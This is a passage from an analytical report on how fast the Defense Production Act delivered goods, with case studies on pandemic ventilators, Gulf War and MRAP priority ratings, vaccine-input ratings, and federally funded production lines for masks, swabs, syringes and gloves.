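The other reading is that Trump ratified work already under way. Kiple said in the same interview that invoking the Act had "shined a light" on the need for ventilators but that Ventec couldn't move any quicker. Ann Marie Uetz, a lawyer for some of the parts suppliers, said the talks with the government had not held up manufacturing, according to Michigan Public (2020). The companies and their lawyers had an interest in appearing willing, but the dates support their account. GM probably could not have found more than 700 parts, converted a plant and shipped working ventilators within 21 days of the memorandum unless it had already started.

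The second reading is clearly right about the first deliveries, which the Act did little or nothing to speed up. It is mostly right about the other 29,946 machines. GM and Ventec could not have built on that scale without a big buyer, but HHS could have bought the same ventilators under an ordinary contract. The Act saved only the time that the memorandum cut from the negotiations, plus any time that the rating saved on parts. If the talks would otherwise have lasted two more weeks, and the companies would have held back mass production until they had a contract, the Act saved about two weeks. If the companies would have carried on at their own risk, as they had since March 17, it saved almost nothing. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of zero to a few weeks.

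The priority rating probably did little to secure the part that came closest to stopping the project. The ventilator could not work without this part, which was made at a factory in a quarantined region of India, where an American rating has no legal force. GM sent people to India that night to help reopen the factory, and the companies then worked with the Indian government, as Baker reported for The Seattle Times. About 80% of the parts came from the United States, where a rating could help, but many of those suppliers were car-parts makers with idle factories and few other customers whose orders a rating could displace.

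### The other ventilator contracts

On April 2 a second memorandum named six more manufacturers, including Philips and General Electric. Within six days Philips had a rated contract for $646.7 million. It agreed to deliver 2,500 ventilators by the end of May and a total of 43,000 by December. According to Philips (2020), the company had delivered 12,300 by the end of August, on schedule, when HHS canceled the remaining 30,700. Because the order was never completed, it has no completion lag. Treating the last delivery as the end would give a lag of 151 days, but the full order was meant to take about nine months.

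The Philips order also shows how much the measured lag depends on the start date. On January 21, the day the United States reported its first coronavirus case, the company emailed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention offering to speed up deliveries under a 2014 contract. Fierce Biotech's *House Democrats say Trump administration overpaid for Philips ventilators by $500M* describes a congressional finding that nothing came of the offer for six weeks. Philips got its contract 6 days after the memorandum, but 78 days after its own email.

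General Electric, working with Ford, got a $336 million rated contract for 50,000 ventilators, all due by July 13, according to MPO (2020). GAO dates the contract April 14, so the award lag was 12 days, the same as GM's. The due date implied a completion lag of 102 days. *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reported that Ford had finished, but only at the start of September, which puts the actual lag at around 150 days. Ford was apparently several weeks late, though it still made ventilators faster than GM.

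In the same April 13 announcement, HHS disclosed a rated contract with Vyaire Medical and an unrated one with Hamilton Medical, for similar numbers of ventilators. Comparing the two could have shown roughly how much a rating speeds up delivery. But by the end of August HHS had cut both contracts to less than a fifth of their original size, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Prematurely Cancels Ventilator Contracts with Three Makers* (2020), so neither shows how quickly the company could have filled its original order.

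The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, began ordering ventilators on March 26, the day before the GM memorandum, and eventually ordered 8,000 from four vendors. It used existing contracts and paid from a revolving fund, so it did not need to seek bids, negotiate prices or wait for money from another department. *Evaluation of Defense Logistics Agency Contracts for Ventilators* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2020) credits this approach with shortening the wait. It does not mention priority ratings, and GAO's list of rated pandemic contracts omits these orders. But the Pentagon routinely rates nearly all its eligible orders, so some or all of these may have been rated.

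The agency ordered quickly, but deliveries were slow. It had received 4,200 ventilators by August. Zoll Medical took until July 19 to finish delivering 2,500, and Cardinal Health needed more than four months to deliver 500. Hamilton had delivered only 98 by December 8, when hundreds more still needed a carbon dioxide sensor. The agency canceled 2,161 of the 8,000 because it had no customers for them. It had also ruled out two other vendors for being too slow. One of them, Draeger, quoted a delivery time of 16 to 18 weeks and had 10,000 ventilators to make for the German government.

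| Order | Rated? | Quantity ordered | Original deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM and Ventec | Yes | 30,000 | End of August | All delivered by August 31 |
| Philips | Yes | 43,000 | December | 12,300 delivered by end of August, rest canceled |
| GE and Ford | Yes | 50,000 | July 13 | All delivered by about September 1 |
| Vyaire | Yes | 22,000 | End of 2020 | Cut to 4,000 at most |
| Hamilton (HHS order) | No | 25,574 | End of 2020 | Cut to 4,518 at most |
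| Defense Logistics Agency | Unclear | 8,000 | Varied by vendor | 4,200 delivered by August, 1,639 due later, 2,161 canceled |

GAO counted nine rated contracts for 180,906 ventilators, worth $2.34 billion. Officials told GAO that nearly all of these had arrived by September 2020, but the officials were probably describing the total after cancellations. By then, HHS had canceled 30,700 machines from Philips and about 18,000 from Vyaire, more than a quarter of the original total. GAO noted that HHS had reduced two contracts but did not give the new quantities.

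GAO's list is also doubtful in places. It includes a $350 million contract with Zoll that HHS had announced as unrated. It omits a $64.1 million contract with General Electric that HHS had announced as rated, according to MLO's *HHS announces new ventilator contracts, orders total over 130,000 ventilators*. The HHS inspector general later found that the office behind these contracts had not always reported its data accurately or monitored the companies' performance properly. The figures for individual companies are more reliable than the totals.

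### Deliveries against demand

The first national wave of COVID-19 peaked in April 2020, and almost none of these ventilators existed by then. On the day HHS announced the GM contract, Michigan Public (2020) reported that most of the machines would arrive well after the projected peak. As of mid-April, HHS expected 6,190 ventilators from all its new contracts by May 8, about 3% of the 187,000 it planned to obtain by the end of the year. Even if every manufacturer had delivered on schedule, hospitals would have had to get through April with the ventilators they already had.

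A few ventilators arrived in time to matter. For Weiss Memorial Hospital in Chicago, ten in April were more useful than thousands would have been in August. Jeffrey Dickerson, a patient there, recovered on one of GM's first machines and recalled the staff saying later that they had been running out of ventilators.

Most of the later ventilators went into storage. On September 1 HHS announced that the national stockpile was full, with nearly 120,000 ventilators ready to send out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020). This count of idle machines is the closest thing to a measure of use. HHS then expected to end up with about 120,000 in all, as Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Will Have Enough Ventilators for Next Wave With New Orders* reported, so only a small share can have been in hospitals at that point. Some hospitals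 may have used theirs and sent them back. The stock was still useful as insurance, since a larger wave came the following winter, but in March the government was not trying to buy ventilators for a second wave.

Some of the ventilators were of little use for treating COVID-19. Only about 50,000 of the 120,000 were types that work best for the sickest patients. HHS and the Defense Logistics Agency also spent $70 million on 11,200 small portable ventilators, the SAVe II+ model. A Washington Post investigation found that these were inadequate for most COVID-19 patients and had sat unused in warehouses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House investigates HHS ventilator deal*. Most of them probably came from a $62.5 million rated contract that GAO lists under July 10. The first-delivery lag counts only usable goods, so a shipment of unsuitable ventilators should not count as the first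 delivery, even if it was prompt.

### Why converting the factory was fast

Factory conversion means switching an existing plant and its workers to a new product. At Kokomo, it took just over three weeks from the start of site preparation to the first delivery, mainly because GM could copy a working production line on a much larger scale without having to invent anything. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared Ventec's ventilator in 2017, and Ventec was already making a couple of hundred a month. Ventec also had automated test systems, which Purvis, whose engineering firm Velentium helped design them, describes as part of the existing production line.

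The Kokomo plant was also suited to the job. It made electronic parts for cars and already had the clean rooms that ventilator production requires, according to WardsAuto's *Federal Contract Clears Way for Ventilator Output*. GM knew how to assemble precise electrical equipment in large numbers. Its workers had not made ventilators before, but the job was closer to their usual work than making body armor is to a furniture maker's.

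The pandemic shutdown of car plants also helped, because GM could call back employees from Kokomo and nearby Marion, and its suppliers had idle machines. The suppliers made all of the roughly 700 components at less than two weeks' notice, according to SupplyChainBrain. Over the whole order, the plant averaged about one ventilator every seven minutes.

Delivery was slower when one of these advantages was missing, as the smaller orders show. In mid-April HHS asked for 1,200 of the SAVe II ventilators that the Defense Logistics Agency had ordered. The design still needed emergency authorization for COVID-19 patients, which the Food and Drug Administration granted on April 24. HHS then asked for an upgraded model and further changes, and the Defense Logistics Agency did not settle the revised order until June 4. The last of the 1,200 arrived by July 31. By then GM, with a design ready to copy,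 had probably delivered more than 15,000.

Idle capacity is the advantage least likely to be available in a future emergency. If car sales had been booming in 2020, GM would have had to divert workers and parts from vehicles that customers were waiting for. A priority rating could have given GM's parts orders precedence, but GM would still have had to persuade workers to switch to ventilators.

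## Priority for goods already in production: armored trucks and vaccine inputs

GM had to convert a factory before it could ship ventilators. The Act works faster when a factory already makes the product and the government only wants its order filled sooner, because a rated order can take effect as soon as the supplier changes its schedule. The Pentagon routinely uses the Act this way, but doing so adds little or nothing to total output.

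### Why capacity caps the gain

Suppose a factory makes *c* units a month and a new buyer orders *Q* units. The factory already owes *U* units to unrated customers and *R* units to customers whose ratings are at least as high as the buyer's would be. Without a rating, the buyer gets the last unit after (U + R + Q) ÷ c months. A rating cuts the wait by U ÷ c months, to (R + Q) ÷ c, but no rating can cut it below Q ÷ c, the time the factory needs to make the order.

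In the earlier example, a factory makes 100 pumps a month and has 1,000 unrated ones on order. A rating saved ten months on a new order for 100 pumps. It would also save ten months on an order for 2,400, but that buyer would still wait two years for the full order. If 900 of the 1,000 pumps already on order had the same rating, the new rating would save only one month.

Real factories can raise *c* somewhat by adding shifts or weekend work, but the rating doesn't provide the money or workers for that.

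### The Gulf War requests

From Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 through February 1991, the Commerce Department received 135 requests for special priorities assistance, the procedure for unblocking late or conflicting rated orders. GAO's *No Evidence That Foreign Suppliers Refused to Support War Effort* (1992) counts 86 requests from American companies seeking faster delivery from other American companies, 44 from foreign companies or governments seeking faster delivery from American companies, and only five from American companies waiting for foreign suppliers. The total excludes cases that the Pentagon settled itself, of which it kept no central record.

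Kenneth Juster, the Commerce official then in charge of the system, told Congress that the goods included aircraft electronics, precision-guided munitions, communications equipment and protective gear against chemical weapons (*Statement of Kenneth I. Juster*, 2001). He said that in most cases the department's help cut delivery times "from months to weeks or from weeks to days." That is plausible for parts that a supplier already made but had scheduled for later. But Juster was also asking Congress to renew the Act, and he gave no dates for individual cases.

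American ratings did not legally bind the five foreign suppliers. Newspapers reported after the war that some foreign firms had refused to put American military orders first and that Washington had needed help from foreign governments in nearly 30 cases. GAO found no evidence of any refusal and only two cases in which Commerce had contacted a foreign government, both involving delays caused by production problems and poor communication.

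For much of this period the Act was not in force. It expired on October 20, 1990, in the middle of the military buildup. President George H. W. Bush signed *Executive Order 12742* 80 days later, on January 8, 1991, about a week before the air war began. The order relied on the Selective Service Act of 1948 and other older laws to keep the existing priority rules in effect. According to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history written for the Army War College, officials used the order to obtain computers, satellite-based mapping systems and activated charcoal for gas masks. Congress renewed the Act in August 1991, but only until September 30 of that year.

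The lapse seems to have done little damage, although GAO gives no monthly totals that might show whether requests or cooperation fell during the 80 days. The older laws mainly cover military purchases, so they would be a weaker substitute in a pandemic.

Some of the largest wartime increases in production had little to do with the priority system. The Institute for Defense Analyses (1994), a research center that works for the Pentagon, published the record of a seminar at which six wartime suppliers described what they had done. Raytheon was already making Patriot missiles at full rate when the Pentagon asked it in August 1990 to speed up the version that could intercept ballistic missiles. The first ones arrived that month, five months early, and Raytheon had delivered more than 600 by January. Survival Technology, which made nerve gas antidotes, was running three shifts a day, seven days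 a week, within two weeks of the government's request. Its annual rate of output rose from 250,000 units in August to 7 million in February. Wellco went from making 1,200 pairs of combat boots a day to 3,000 in about three months.

The suppliers generally thought the process for getting a DX rating was too slow to help in such a short war. Raytheon applied for one for the Patriot but solved its problems directly with its suppliers. SoPakCo, which packed military rations, planned to increase output sevenfold but fell short because the government did not provide enough food to pack. A priority rating for SoPakCo's products would not have eased that shortage. All the suppliers agreed that they could have responded in time only with production lines that were already running. Restarting a closed line, even for basic items, could easily have taken longer than the six-month buildup.

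### Armored trucks for Iraq

In 2007 roadside bombs were causing about three-quarters of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the military wanted thousands of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicles, heavy armored trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts. In May, Defense Secretary Robert Gates declared the trucks the Pentagon's most important purchase. He also approved a DX rating for them, which put them ahead of nearly every other military order and all civilian ones.

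Deliveries then rose from 64 trucks in May to 1,189 in December. The figures below for May 2007 onward come from GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). Those for the first three months are calculated from running totals in *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2009), later GAO testimony on the same program.

| Month | Planned deliveries | Actual deliveries |
|---|---|---|
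| February 2007 | 10 | 10 |
| March | 19 | 19 |
| April | 46 | 48 |
| May (top priority declared) | 74 | 64 |
| June | 90 | 72 |
| July | 154 | 161 |
| August | 199 | 183 |
| September | 269 | 314 |
| October | 418 | 453 |
| November | 929 | 842 |
| December | 1,076 | 1,189 |
| January 2008 | 1,265 | 929 |
| February | 1,293 | 1,428 |
| March | 1,097 | 1,285 |
| April | 1,100 | 1,042 |
| May | 1,068 | 1,082 |

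Seven months after the declaration, output had reached more than 1,000 trucks a month. By November 2008, after 18 months, the factories had produced about 14,200, roughly the number on order that summer. But the rating can't account for the whole rise, because deliveries had already grown almost fivefold between February and April 2007, before Gates acted, and much else changed that year.

The biggest change was in the program's funding, which grew from $1.3 billion in November 2006 to $24.5 billion in February 2008 (Mann 2008, *Survivable Vehicles for the Warfighters*, a presentation by the program's manager). Without that money, a priority rating on an order for a few hundred trucks would have produced only those few hundred. The money also let the Marine Corps, which bought the trucks, sign contracts with nine companies, each for up to 4,100 trucks a year. It dropped two that failed to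 deliver test vehicles on time or to meet the requirements. Five companies ended up with nearly all the orders, and four of those five had long experience building vehicles in large numbers.

The companies also offered designs that needed little development. Sullivan considers the MRAP program different from slower ones mainly in that the Pentagon asked only for what existing technology could do. The Pentagon then ordered thousands of trucks before it finished testing them. This saved time but left the military with more than 100 trucks it never sent to troops, and others that needed repairs or design changes.

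Shortages of steel and tires could have delayed the trucks, so the secretary of the Army waived a rule that required armor plate to come from the United States or Canada, and the Pentagon paid to expand steel and tire production. Some truck makers bought steel and other parts with their own money before they had orders.

The rating probably mattered most for parts. Mann counts 62 major suppliers for 15 critical components, but only three made the diesel engines. Axles, steel and tires were also in short supply. A truck maker with a DX rating could get its axles ahead of a company building other military vehicles under a DO rating. Sullivan concludes that the program got more critical materials with the rating than it would have without it, but neither GAO review estimates how many weeks this saved. The benefit was probably small at 64 trucks a month and much larger at 1,000, when the program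 needed a large share of what the parts makers could produce.

Even then the rating did not prevent shortages. In January 2008, two companies ran short of parts, and deliveries fell 336 trucks below plan. The companies made up almost all of the shortfall over the next two months.

Trucks left the factory without radios, navigation equipment or the jammers that block remote-controlled bombs. Workers installed this equipment at a government site in Charleston, South Carolina. The first ten trucks waited an average of almost 14 days for this work to start and took another 14 to finish. By March 2008 the whole process took less than ten days. The trucks then had to travel to the war zone. Stars and Stripes (2007) reported that in August 2007 a defense official expected fewer than half as many trucks to be there by the end of the year as the Pentagon had hoped. On December 19, the Department of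 Defense (2007) was about to pass a goal of 1,500 trucks delivered to Iraq, and factories had made about 3,300 by the end of that month. GAO's 2008 review found about 2,500 fewer trucks in use than had been delivered, a gap equal to more than two months of production.

The longest delay came before the first contract, when there was no order for a priority rating to speed up. Marine commanders asked for armored vehicles in February 2005, and the Marine Corps first responded with extra armor for its Humvees. It signed the first MRAP contract in November 2006, 21 months after the request, and the first trucks arrived three months later.

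### Ratings for vaccine makers

COVID-19 vaccine makers faced a similar shortage of inputs in 2020, but they were competing with one another for them. All six companies in Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, eventually had priority ratings. DVIDS, the US military's news service, lists them as Moderna, AstraZeneca, Novavax, Janssen (the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary), Sanofi and Pfizer. The first ratings for vaccines and treatments came between July and September 2020, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021). Pfizer received its rating later than the other companies.

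Agencies also placed 20 ratings on vaccine supplies such as syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment between March 2020 and June 2021. The vaccine makers passed their own ratings down to suppliers of filters, chemicals and the sterile plastic bags that line bioreactors, the tanks in which some vaccines grow. Warp Speed staff helped them trace a shortage back to the maker of one custom screw.

Shortages continued despite the ratings. By December 2020, officials had rated 18 supply contracts, but vaccine companies told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that normally shipped within a week. The waits might have been longer without ratings, and the companies later told GAO that the ratings had helped keep supplies steady. But once several vaccine makers had the same rating, which increased *R* and reduced *U* in the formula, it no longer put any of them ahead of the others.

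More output would have helped all of them. According to FreightWaves, a logistics news site, Warp Speed spent more than $18 billion to develop and buy vaccines and $1.5 billion to expand the contract factories that made them, but much less on the equipment and supplies those factories needed. One exception was $340 million for glass vials.

Pfizer had turned down federal money for research and sold the government 100 million vaccine doses under a contract worth nearly $2 billion. It lacked a priority rating, and from September 2020 it warned that shipments would slow unless the government ordered suppliers to put it first, Talking Points Memo reported. Scarce supplies included lipids, the fatty molecules that protect the vaccine's genetic material. By December, according to Fierce Pharma, Pfizer was offering more doses in the first half of 2021 on condition that suppliers filled its orders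 quickly.

Officials had a reason to hesitate before giving Pfizer a priority rating, because it could slow Moderna, whose vaccine was just as urgent. Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's chief scientific adviser, said in an interview that the vaccine makers used the same materials and that the government had secured priority for the companies that worked with it on research, development and manufacturing (Fortune, 2020). Officials also said they did not know how many doses Pfizer would deliver, because its contract required little reporting about delays. Pfizer disputed this and told NPR it had been fully open (Michigan Public).

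On December 23, 2020, Pfizer and the government announced a deal for another 100 million doses. Pfizer had asked for help under the Act to deliver them, but Talking Points Memo reported that it was unclear whether the Trump administration had agreed. On February 5, 2021, the Biden administration gave Pfizer priority for two items. Wang (2021), in *Govt. Gives Pfizer Priority Access To Vaccine Supplies Under DPA*, identified them as filling pumps and tangential flow filtration units, which purify and concentrate the vaccine. This help came about five months after Pfizer's first warnings.

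The White House announced two other uses of the Act on the same day, to expand production of home tests and surgical gloves. Tim Manning, the official in charge of COVID-19 supplies, said one of the three uses would have an immediate effect, one would take months and one would help over the long term, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2021). The Pfizer rating was the immediate one, since Pfizer's factories were already running.

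How many doses it added is unclear. According to Fortune (2021), Pfizer had supplied 40 million doses by February 17 and had promised 120 million by the end of March, so it needed to average more than 13 million a week for six weeks, about three times its pace until then. Pfizer was also expanding its factories, and faster deliveries of pumps and filters would have helped only where those parts were the bottleneck. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, traces how the government placed ratings on vaccine contracts and companies passed them along supply chains. In the working-paper version, Bown credits the rated contracts of 2020 with helping to produce hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021. Those contracts also came with billions of dollars and guaranteed sales, so it is hard to judge how much the rating contributed.

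Converting another company's factory took much longer. On March 2, 2021, President Biden announced that Merck, whose own vaccine candidates had failed, would help make Johnson & Johnson's, and that the government would use the Act to help equip two Merck plants, one to make the vaccine's active substance and the other to put finished vaccine into vials. In February 2022 The New York Times reported that Johnson & Johnson's plant in Leiden, in the Netherlands, was still the only one making usable batches. Merck therefore took at least 11 months to deliver any of the active substance, if it ever did. There is no clear public date for the first usable vials from its other plant.

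### The customers who move down

A rating that moves one customer ahead delays others, and it can leave the supplier with the loss. In an early court case that Bell describes, Lockheed had ordered two large machine tools from Kearney and Trecker for a secret Air Force project. When the Air Force sped up its schedule, the government made the toolmaker serve Lockheed first. Kearney and Trecker missed a delivery to Rolls-Royce, which canceled a $625,000 order. The toolmaker sued the government and lost. The court accepted that the government had probably frustrated the Rolls-Royce contract but ruled that it had not taken the toolmaker's property.

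Priority ratings can also delay treatment for patients. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, which can damage sight. Catalent, the contractor that filled the drug's vials, had given Horizon's production slots to rated vaccine orders, and Horizon didn't expect new supplies until the spring of 2021. The link between the rating and the delay is unusually direct, because both products needed the same filling line. One COVID-19 vaccine maker also warned GAO that ratings could reduce supplies of other lifesaving products, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. After storms cut production of plastic resin on the Gulf Coast, agencies tried to make sure that makers of both syringes and fire hoses could get some.

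The largest dispute was with India. On April 16, 2021, Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to lift what Poonawalla called an embargo on raw material exports. The company, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, needed American bags, filters and other supplies to make the AstraZeneca and Novavax vaccines. India was then entering its deadliest wave of infections.

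American officials replied that there was no embargo. They said suppliers could export whatever they liked once they had filled their rated orders, and that the real problem was that global demand exceeded supply. They were legally correct that there was no embargo, since a rating sets the order of deliveries and doesn't prohibit exports. But the difference may not matter much to a customer whose order is unrated. If a filter maker needs all its output for six months to fill rated orders, the Serum Institute gets no filters from it during that time.

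The government's next steps supported the complaint. In late April it sent India supplies from its own order for AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the White House said were enough for more than 20 million doses. The United States never authorized that vaccine. On June 3 the administration removed the priority ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had a Covid vaccine in use in the United States. Those companies had held priority for months while the Serum Institute was short of materials for two of the same vaccines. Officials had good reason to grant the ratings in 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would work. By the spring of 2021 Americans had other vaccines, and the case for keeping the ratings was much weaker.

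Still, the ratings did not shut down production abroad. Bown found that vaccine output in India and the European Union overtook American output soon after early 2021. A single redirected order was enough to make 20 million doses, but nobody knows exactly how many more the Serum Institute would have made without the ratings.

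## Adding production lines: masks, swabs, syringes and gloves

When factories are already running at full capacity, a priority rating only changes which buyers wait. To get more goods, the government has to pay for more machines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it paid for new production lines and plants for masks, test swabs, syringes and medical gloves, which manufacturers already knew how to make. Some of the money came through Title III of the Act, but most came from health funds outside it. Mask output rose sixfold in about a year, but most of the glove factories had made nothing three years after the government funded them.

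### The pandemic totals

By the end of September 2020, GAO had counted 43 contracts and agreements, initially worth about $3.9 billion. Twenty-five were priority-rated contracts, worth about $3.3 billion, and 18 were projects to expand production, worth $637 million. In the first six months, agencies committed about five times as much to buying goods ahead of other customers as to expanding production.

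A year later GAO had counted 73 rated contracts and orders, 60 expansion projects and one voluntary agreement. Half of the projects, worth $1.8 billion, were for COVID-19 tests and testing materials. Another 18, worth $958 million, were for protective equipment. Only six of the 60 used Title III, but the others worked in much the same way, so they are also useful evidence of how long such projects take. FEMA began setting up the voluntary agreement in April 2020 but did not hold the first meeting until October. Both officials and industry representatives later told GAO that the agreement had come too late to matter much.

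By September 2021, companies had completed 19 of the 60 projects, meaning they had started producing at the higher rate they had agreed to. The Pentagon expected 29 more to be finished within a year and the last 12 by September 2024. Some of the unfinished projects were only a few weeks old.

### N95 respirators

N95 respirators are close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. Before 2020, American factories met most of the country's demand, which came largely from construction, mining and other industries. When hospitals suddenly needed far more, the government used the Act to buy respirators from existing lines and to pay for new lines.

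HHS and FEMA placed 12 rated orders with five companies for about 889 million N95s and similar respirators. On April 2, 2020, President Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to use the Act to get N95s from any "subsidiary or affiliate" of 3M. FEMA placed its first rated order with 3M 13 days later and had received 166.5 million respirators by September 10. Many were probably imports. *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (Bown 2022) describes an American effort to reserve supplies that a US-based multinational, apparently 3M, was making in China. The imports helped American hospitals but did not come from new American capacity. HHS, which had placed larger orders than FEMA, gave GAO no delivery figures for its N95s.

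The new lines started with a $133 million plan for N95 mask production that the Pentagon announced on April 11, the first use of Title III in the pandemic. A White House task force had approved it the night before, but the plan had been in the works since at least March 20, according to the Washington Examiner's *Defense Department to inject $133M into N95 mask production* (2020). The Air Force Research Laboratory, which houses the Pentagon's Title III office, reported finalizing the contracts within five days of the approval, though GAO dates 3M's award April 17, a week after the approval. 3M received $76 million, O&M Halyard $29 million and Honeywell $27.4 million. Defense officials told GAO that getting the presidential determination required for Title III awards usually takes 6 to 12 months, but a waiver for the pandemic removed that step.

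The Department of Defense announced that the money would raise production by more than 39 million masks over 90 days, or more than 13 million a month. American factories were already making about 46 million a month in March. The same announcement described an increase in capacity "to over 39 million", which can't be a national monthly rate because it is lower than March's output.

Mayer Brown (2020), a law firm, reported that 3M planned to add 13 million masks a month by June, partly by turning one of its equipment suppliers into a mask maker. Halyard planned to buy five more machines and add 25 million masks within six months, then 12.5 million a month. Two more awards in May, to 3M and Moldex-Metric, brought the planned increase to 822 million masks a year, or about 68 million a month.

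Monthly respirator output reached 281 million by May 2021, according to GAO, more than estimated American demand. Four federally funded projects supplied a little over 50 million of the 235 million increase, or about a fifth. The manufacturers' own investments presumably account for most of the rest. The government may deserve some credit for those too, since its orders for 889 million respirators gave the companies a good reason to expand.

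The new lines also came too late to end the shortage in 2020. In early September, FEMA did not expect supply to catch up with demand until January 2021, and it had unfilled requests for more than 2.7 million medical N95s. Imports arrived sooner. Bown found that China's exports of protective equipment had mostly resumed by April 2020 and then surged, though at very high prices. That April, HHS also used the allocation power to make two American companies sell it a shipment of imported masks.

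### Swabs, syringes and vials

Testing for COVID-19 required nasal swabs, and Puritan Medical Products was one of the few American companies that made them. On April 28, 2020, Puritan and its partner Hardwood Products received $75.5 million to add capacity for 20 million swabs a month. A second award of $51.2 million, on July 29, was meant to add 45 million a month. The second award cost less than a third as much per swab of added capacity, perhaps because Puritan could use buildings and equipment that the first had paid for. Copan, another swab maker, received a smaller award on August 31. Officials expected the three awards to yield about 422 million extra swabs by January 2021.

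Those figures are promises, and GAO did not publish Puritan's monthly output before or after the awards. GAO did report that a company that had expanded swab production with Title III money closed one of its sites in late 2023 because demand had fallen. GAO does not name the company, but it was probably Puritan. The first three N95 awards and Puritan's first award add up to $208 million, the same as GAO's total for the Pentagon's Title III spending on health supplies, so that spending probably did not fund another swab maker.

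In the main syringe project, ApiJect Systems America won $138 million on May 8, 2020, for capacity to make 540 million syringes a year, due by the end of 2020. Its product was a plastic syringe filled with vaccine at a factory. A line for ordinary syringes would have required nothing from vaccine companies, but ApiJect needed one of them to adopt its device and regulators to approve the combination. Vaccine makers shipped their doses in vials in 2021, so ApiJect's capacity would have been little use in the first vaccination campaign even if it had been ready on time. Hospitals could still use conventional syringes, which HHS had ordered from three other suppliers under rated contracts in May 2020.

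Operation Warp Speed spent $340 million on glass vials, but GAO's list includes only $230 million for all vaccine-supply projects, so the list must omit at least some of the vial spending. Without dates for the new vial lines, it is impossible to calculate their lag.

### Gloves

The United States imported nearly all its nitrile gloves, the synthetic rubber gloves that hospitals use for examinations. In September 2020, FEMA had unfilled requests for more than 149 million. The national stockpile held 2 million, against a goal of about 4.5 billion (*HHS woefully behind in stocking gloves for strategic national stockpile, GAO says*, Becker's Hospital Review). An early award, $22.4 million to Renco in July 2020, was supposed to produce 225 million gloves by January 2021.

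Most of the money came later, between May and September 2021, when agencies funded ten projects for gloves and their raw materials. They expected these projects to add 1.5 billion gloves a month by September 2024. That would have been 18 billion a year in a country that used more than 100 billion a year, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. factories pop up to make medical gloves, spurred by pandemic* (2022). Senator JD Vance wrote in *Vance Letter to HHS on PPE Shortages* (2024) that the awards totaled $574 million to six glove companies and $267 million to two companies for nitrile rubber.

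The letter, which two other Republican senators also signed, said in February 2024 that none of the funded facilities was operating and no project was complete. The senators were attacking the Biden administration, but The Baltimore Banner found only slightly more progress that year, with two of the six glove companies making gloves. One was Showa, the only established glove manufacturer among them. Both accounts could be right, because Showa already had a factory in Alabama and could have made gloves there before finishing the government-funded lines. Neither account says how many gloves were made, so actual output cannot be compared with the 1.5 billion a month.

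United Safety Technology, a company founded in 2020, won a $96.1 million contract to make gloves in a former steelworks warehouse near Baltimore. At a groundbreaking in March 2022, officials and executives promised 2,000 jobs and production within a year. Two years later the company had made no gloves, and HHS had terminated its contract for cause. Its founder, Dan Izhaky, told the Baltimore Banner that private investors withdrew when it became clear that Chinese manufacturers would charge less.

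Blue Star NBR got further, using $123 million in federal money to build a plant in Wythe County, Virginia, that could make 90,000 tons of nitrile rubber a year (Cardinal News, *CEO remains optimistic about stalled Wythe County glove factory project*, 2023). The plant was ready in spring 2023 (Becker's Hospital Review, *$123M nitrile glove plant in stasis after temporary shortage*), but the company still needed $60 million to connect the utilities and $170 million for a glove factory next door. The rubber plant never opened, and hundreds of motors from its reactors ended up in a storage shed.

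At a third site, in New Hampshire, a company acquired four high-speed glove lines, but by November 2023 it had not fully assembled them and had recently laid off more than 100 workers, according to WMHT (2023).

At least one of the funded companies now sells gloves. The U.S. Medical Glove Company received $63.6 million. *U.S. Medical Glove Co*, by ASPR (the HHS office that oversaw the program), credits the award with creating up to 3,000 jobs. In June 2026, about five years after the award, the company's *U.S.-Made Gloves Receiving Widespread Acclaim* (2026) announced that airport security officers were approved to use its gloves.

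### The lags compared

Lags for the two Title III projects in the table start on March 27, 2020, when an executive order gave HHS and the Department of Homeland Security Title III powers over medical supplies. Starting from the White House approval on April 10 would cut the award lag for N95s to 5 to 7 days. Projects outside the Act had no invocation, so their delivery and completion lags start at the award.

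| Project | Federal money | Award lag | First-delivery lag | Completion lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N95 lines at 3M, Honeywell and Halyard | $133 million | 19 to 21 days | 2 to 3 months planned, actual date unknown | Probably 14 months or less |
| Puritan swabs, first award | $75.5 million | 32 days | Unknown | 20 months or less planned, actual date unknown |
| ApiJect syringes | $138 million | Outside the Act | Unknown | 8 months planned, actual date unknown |
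| Renco gloves, first award | $22.4 million | Outside the Act | 6 months or less planned, actual date unknown | More than 43 months |
| Showa gloves | $81 million | Outside the Act | Unknown for the new lines | About 3 years planned, unfinished in February 2024 |
| U.S. Medical Glove | $63.6 million | Outside the Act | About 5 years at most | Unfinished in February 2024 |
| United Safety Technology gloves | $96.1 million | Outside the Act | No gloves by 2024 | HHS terminated the contract |
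| Blue Star rubber | $123 million | Outside the Act | No rubber by 2024 | Plant built in about 2 years but never opened |

The "unfinished" entries are based on the senators' letter. Even if the senators judged one or two companies too harshly, those errors could not explain such a large gap between masks and gloves.

### Why the masks came and most of the gloves did not

The N95 makers started with working factories, trained staff and a respirator that regulators had already approved. Halyard, for example, needed five machines. United Safety Technology had to turn a warehouse into a factory and hire a workforce while learning to make gloves. Showa already knew how to make gloves, but it still expected to take until 2024 to finish its dozen new lines, each about five stories tall.

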